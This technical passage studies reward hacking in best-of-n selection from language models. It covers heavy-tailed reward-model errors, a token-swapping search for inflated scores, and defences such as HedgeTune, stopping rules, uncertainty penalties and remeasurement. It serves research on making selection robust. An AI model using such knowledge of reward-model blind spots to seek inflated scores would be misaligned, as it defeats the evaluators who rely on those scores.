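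Contamination and dependence can also occur together. If a reward model's heavy-tailed gross errors fall mainly on rambling answers that are worse than average, the curve levels off at the average quality of the affected answers, as in the example of the smiling dummies. This would explain how a curve can fall below the base model's level and then stop falling. A developer could test this explanation by grading a random sample of the kind of answer the reward model overrates most and comparing the sample's average quality with the level at which the curve flattens.

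## Choosing well when the share of gross errors is unknown

The formulas for the best score and the best number of candidates require ε and the shape of the noise, but a chooser seldom knows either. Past scores can put an upper limit on ε, but they contain little information about gross errors too rare to have occurred yet, so the chooser has to allow for those another way.

### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

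In an early test, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. They also had a chat model, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 short texts for Starling to score.

They judged the tails partly from probability plots, which plot the sorted scores against values typical of a reference distribution. On a normal plot, normal scores lie close to a straight line. On an exponential plot, a heavy upper tail curves upward more and more steeply, while a tail as light as the normal's bends downward.

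They also used the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a tail shrinks. Sort the sample from the largest value, x₁, downward and compare the top K values with the next one:

H = (1/K) · [ln(x₁ / xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ / xₖ₊₁)], where k = K

If the probability of exceeding x shrinks like x^(−α), these logarithms average about 1/α, so H estimates 1/α with a standard error of about H/√K. A small K makes the estimate noisy, and a large K brings in values from the middle of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold. Analysts therefore plot H against K and look for a range where H stays roughly constant.

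Starling's scores for the texts that Llama wrote looked roughly normal, and H never levelled off. The smaller model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were probably light-tailed on the kind of text that matters in practice.

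Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so they also ran a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24, and Llama would write that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340). A model altered to produce it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original, about the same as picking the best of 1.7 million answers. Its average score would rise by only 0.026. The search found no easy way to get enormous scores, though a better search might.

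Scores from newer reward models also depart from the normal distribution, but mostly through skew. Yano and colleagues fitted several distributions to the scores that Skywork Qwen3-8B gave to incorrect answers in competition mathematics. The normal distribution and Student's t, which allows heavier tails, each passed their test of fit for 9 percent of problems. A skewed normal passed for 41 percent.

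If error is independent of true value, a heavy upper tail in the errors always produces one in the scores, so light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors. Expected true value can still dip as the score increases, because contaminated normal errors are also light-tailed. A sample of a few thousand scores may contain none of the gross errors.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose none of the 16,000 scores contained a recognisable gross error. If the true share of such errors were ε, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − ε)^16,000. This falls below 5 percent once ε exceeds 0.00019, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that ε is at most 0.00019. For a clean sample of any large size N, the corresponding upper limit is about 3/N.

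The earlier rule for best-of-n, n · ln n ≈ 1/ε, converts this limit on ε into a number of candidates. The last column gives the best n if ε equals the limit and any upward gross error wins.

| Clean draws | Upper limit on ε | Best n at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 77 |
| 16,000 | 0.019% | 800 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 32,000 |

A closer calculation gives about 960 for the third row, so a clean sample of 16,000 is large enough for choosing among several hundred candidates but not among many thousands. With 8,000 candidates and ε at the limit, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one has an upward gross error. To be confident that n candidates are not too many, a developer needs about 3n · ln n clean draws, which is always many more than n.

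The limit also applies only to the population that produced the sample. If one kind of prompt made up 1 percent of the 16,000 draws, it contributed only 160. For that kind of prompt, ε could be nearly 2 percent, and the best n could be as low as 18. A gross error can be recognised only if its score stands out or someone grades the answer. If an error gave a terrible answer an ordinary high score, no one would notice it in a plot of the scores.

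### Ranking by expected value

An official with a list of scored options should rank them by m(u), the expected true value given the score u, instead of by u itself. The table shows this ranking for five options under several assumptions about gross errors, with τ = σ = 1. The gross errors are either normal with a standard deviation of 3 or standard Cauchy.

| Score | No gross errors | 10%, normal | 1%, normal | 0.1%, normal | 1%, Cauchy |
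|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.84 | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.74 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

Without the last option, the option that scored 7 ranks first by raw score. But with 1 percent normal contamination, the option that scored 4 has the highest expected true value, at 1.84 compared with 0.73 for the 7.

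An official who assumes that ε is 1 percent still does reasonably well if it is actually ten times higher or lower. If ε is 0.1 percent, the chosen score of 4 has an expected true value of 1.98, compared with 2.38 for the best choice. If ε is 10 percent, the figures are 1.12 and 1.22. The losses are small because a tenfold change in ε moves the peak in expected true value by only about one unit of score.

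The value of the option that scores 20, however, depends almost entirely on the shape of the tail. It is the best of the five with 1 percent normal contamination, at 2.00, but the worst with a Cauchy component, at 0.10. An official who wrongly assumes normal gross errors picks the 20 and loses 1.98 compared with the best choice, while one who wrongly assumes Cauchy errors picks the 5 and loses only 0.30. An official who is unsure should therefore assume the heavier tail.

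The official can also include uncertainty about ε in the calculation. For a single score, this is equivalent to using the average value of ε, because the density of the scores is linear in ε. If 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are equally plausible, the official should use their average, 3.7 percent, rather than the middle value, 1 percent.

Doubt about the tail has a different effect, because an extreme score is evidence about the tail's shape. With ε at 1 percent, a score of 20 is about 3 million times as likely under the Cauchy component as under the normal one. Even if the official had given the Cauchy only one chance in a thousand, the score would make the Cauchy nearly certain, and m(20) would be about 0.10. A small but nonzero initial probability of heavy tails is therefore enough to prevent the mistake.

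### Can Bayesian reasoning remove the problem?

Ranking by m(u) applies Bayes' rule. The *AISC team report* argues that, if the beliefs are correct, this ranking removes the problem as far as the available information allows. Unlike a raw score, m(u) already accounts for the errors that selection favours, so the true value of the option with the highest m equals its m on average.

The same report then explains that this falls short in practice because nobody has perfectly correct beliefs. A real chooser maximises an estimate of m, which is again an imperfect proxy, so selection favours options whose expected value the chooser has overestimated. The official who is sure that gross errors are normal, and therefore picks the 20, makes this mistake. If the chooser adds beliefs about how wrong the first beliefs might be, the result is another estimate with the same weakness, though the team hopes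 the first round of correction at least narrows the gap.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) withdraws Abram Demski's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart. Demski argues that the usual guarantees need realizability, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Without it, a Bayesian can keep forecasting too high even after seeing many forecasts fail. Demski prefers to require calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the forecasts by systematically raising or lowering them. An agency can check calibration against its record, but only for scores that occur often. Demski concedes that extreme values "you've rarely encountered would remain a concern".

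Stuart Armstrong, whose argument Demski was answering, agreed that realizability is necessary. He replied that adding the right information about uncertainty reduces the problem, but left open whether this can eliminate it.

For contaminated noise with independent errors, Armstrong's more hopeful view is largely justified. The unknowns are the share of gross errors and the shape of the error distribution's tail, and a broad prior can cover both. Demski's objection is stronger when errors depend on true value. An official who assumes that errors are independent, symmetric and most common near zero will never expect a high-scoring option to be worse than average, however clearly the record shows otherwise. The prior for true values also matters. If real breakthroughs are possible, an official who uses a normal prior will dismiss a genuine score of 20 along with the false ones.

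### Fitting the curve to graded answers

A developer who can grade some answers need not assume any particular noise. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both a reward-model score and a true reward, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive model. It works in three steps:

1. Convert each reward-model score into its percentile, x, between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate r(x), the average true reward at each percentile.
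3. Find the n at which the slope of the best-of-n curve is zero, by solving ∫₀¹ r(x) · (1 + n · ln x) · x^(n−1) dx = 0, and round it.

The algorithm can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). When λ is 0, all the answers are equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model accurate except in the top 5 percent of scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With 50 candidates, the highest scorer comes from that top 5 percent about 92 percent of the time. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

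HedgeTune relies on the claim that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, which is false in general. In the earlier counterexample, where the curve rises until n = 2 and then dips, a search that starts between 5 and 100 would settle on n = 10, the bottom of the dip. A developer can avoid this by computing the whole curve from the same graded answers and choosing the n where it is highest.

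A harder limitation is the number of graded answers. The winner among n candidates usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of scores, so with 10,000 graded answers the estimate for n = 1,000 depends on about ten of them. If gross errors are rarer than one in 10,000, the sample will probably contain none, and the fitted curve will keep rising past the true peak.

### Stopping without grades

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no grades. As answers to a question arrive, the rule fits a mixture of two normals to their scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. Sampling can stop only if the other component has the wider spread. The rule then computes the turnover scale, n*, by putting the means and standard deviations of the two components into the earlier formula. Sampling stops once the number of answers is at least 32 and at least n*.

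The table gives the results with a budget of 8,192 answers per question. The hacking cases are those in which more sampling eventually lowers accuracy.

| Reward model | All cases, without and with stopping | Hacking cases, without and with stopping | Sampling cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% and 35.0% | 5.7% and 11.6% | 32% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% and 37.3% | 3.7% and 7.9% | 28% |
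| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% and 37.6% | 17.9% and 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% and 39.4% | 4.9% and 8.6% | 28% |

The rule mainly saves computation, since overall accuracy barely changes. Even in the hacking cases, it recovers only part of the loss. With the first reward model, stopping at 32 answers would have given 19.0 percent accuracy in those cases instead of 11.6 percent.

The rule can do harm when incorrect answers have the higher mean and correct answers have the wider spread, because it then stops before accuracy recovers. This combination occurred in 1.4 percent of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would reduce that to 0.4 percent, but it would also reduce the share of cases where stopping could help from 71 to 57 percent.

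The rule also does not address rare gross errors, because the two components of its mixture represent correct and incorrect answers, both of which are common. If one answer in 1,000 has a gross error, the first few hundred answers will usually contain none, and the mixture fitted to them will not show the risk.

### Penalising unusual answers

In Neyman's labelled trials, the agency could pass over high scores from noisy trials because it knew which trials were noisy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for a substitute for such labels. They assume that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually scores, so they estimate how unusual each answer is and lower its score accordingly.

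They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. On a familiar kind of answer the prediction is accurate, and on an unusual one it tends to be poor. The method then picks the answer with the highest value of

score − λ · (prediction error)

where the prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. Training needs example prompts and answers but no grades.

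Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the small network only on GSM8K. In each pair of figures, the first is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, and the second is the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
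| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K and much of it on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. But on two of the three tests, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently poor on those tasks, so we can't tell from these results how much the penalty would help with a good one.

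Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. A separate comparison on GSM8K used a weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). With 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5 percent at a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 percent at 0.8. Choosing the weight well therefore still requires some graded answers.

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting with linear rewards. The method also depends on the reward model's gross errors occurring on unusual answers. It can't detect a familiar-looking answer that the reward model overrates, and it penalises answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

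### Spreading the choice over several candidates

Another approach is to not always take the answer with the top score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and gives a more cautious rule whose performance does not fall as n grows. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses for comparison a version of this rule that scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and draws an answer with probability proportional to 1 + r/λ, where r is the scaled score.

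Such weights limit the damage from gross errors. With many candidates, the chance of picking an answer with a gross error is at most ε times the ratio of the highest weight to the average weight. If the average scaled score is 0.5, that ratio is at most 2. If one answer in 1,000 has a gross error, the rule then picks such an answer at most about one time in 500, however many candidates there are. The same limit applies to the best answers, so the cautious rule soon stops improving.

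The exponential weights of soft best-of-n allow much stronger selection. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) give a bound on the KL divergence from the original model. As the number of candidates grows, the bound levels off at the inverse temperature (λ in HedgeTune's notation). They find that the smoothing in soft best-of-n helps most when the reward model is poor.

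Hsu and colleagues move between linear and exponential weights separately for each prompt. They apply the Hill estimator to the gaps between the highest scores and the maximum of 1, using the top √n scores, to get a number κ. The weight of an answer is then

[1 + (q − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(q − 1)), where q = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts. A small κ brings q close to 1 and the weights close to exponential. A large κ brings q close to 2, where the weights are linear.

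They tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. In their graphs, the method generally reaches a higher true reward than the linear rule and avoids the later decline of best-of-n.

Because the scores have a maximum, "heavy tail" in this method means that many answers score near the top and not, as usual, that a few errors are enormous. The estimate uses only the scores, so it cannot distinguish a group of excellent answers from a group of overrated ones. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters. Gross errors of similar size would produce such clusters.

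### Measuring the finalists again

A second, independent measurement helps even when the tail is unknown. If each measurement has a gross error with probability ε, both have one with probability ε². When ε is 1 percent, that is one option in 10,000.

Measuring again helps most for the options at the top of the list. Selection makes it likely that a winner's first score contains a gross error, but the chance of one in the second score is still only 1 percent.

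Suppose an agency has 1,000 options, τ = σ = 1, ε is 1 percent, and gross errors are so large that any option with an upward one outscores every option without one. About five options will have inflated scores, and if each option is measured once, the winner's expected true value is 0.02. Suppose the agency then measures the top 20 again, discards any option whose two scores differ by more than 5, and picks the highest average among the rest. Two ordinary measurements of the same option differ by more than 5 only about four times in 10,000, so the check removes few sound options. The five inflated ones almost always fail it. By a rough calculation, the winner's expected true value rises to about 2.6. This is higher than the 2.29 from a single round with no gross errors, because the average of two measurements also has less ordinary noise. The method takes only 20 extra measurements and doesn't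 require an estimate of ε.

Retesting also keeps real breakthroughs from being discarded. An option whose true value is 20 would score about 20 again, whereas ranking by m(u) would have ruled it out after the first score.

This all assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose that in one case in ten, whatever inflated the first score inflates the second by a similar amount. Each option then has a 0.0005 chance of passing the check with two inflated scores, and there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. Such an option looks like the safest choice on the list because its two high scores agree. The contaminated Roman pot is misleading in the same way.

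Running a reward model twice on the same answer is useless for this purpose, because it gives the same score. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may also have learned to overrate long answers. A human grader, or a model trained on different data, is more likely to make different mistakes. The developer can measure the overlap by collecting answers that the first model badly overrated and counting how many the second also overrates.
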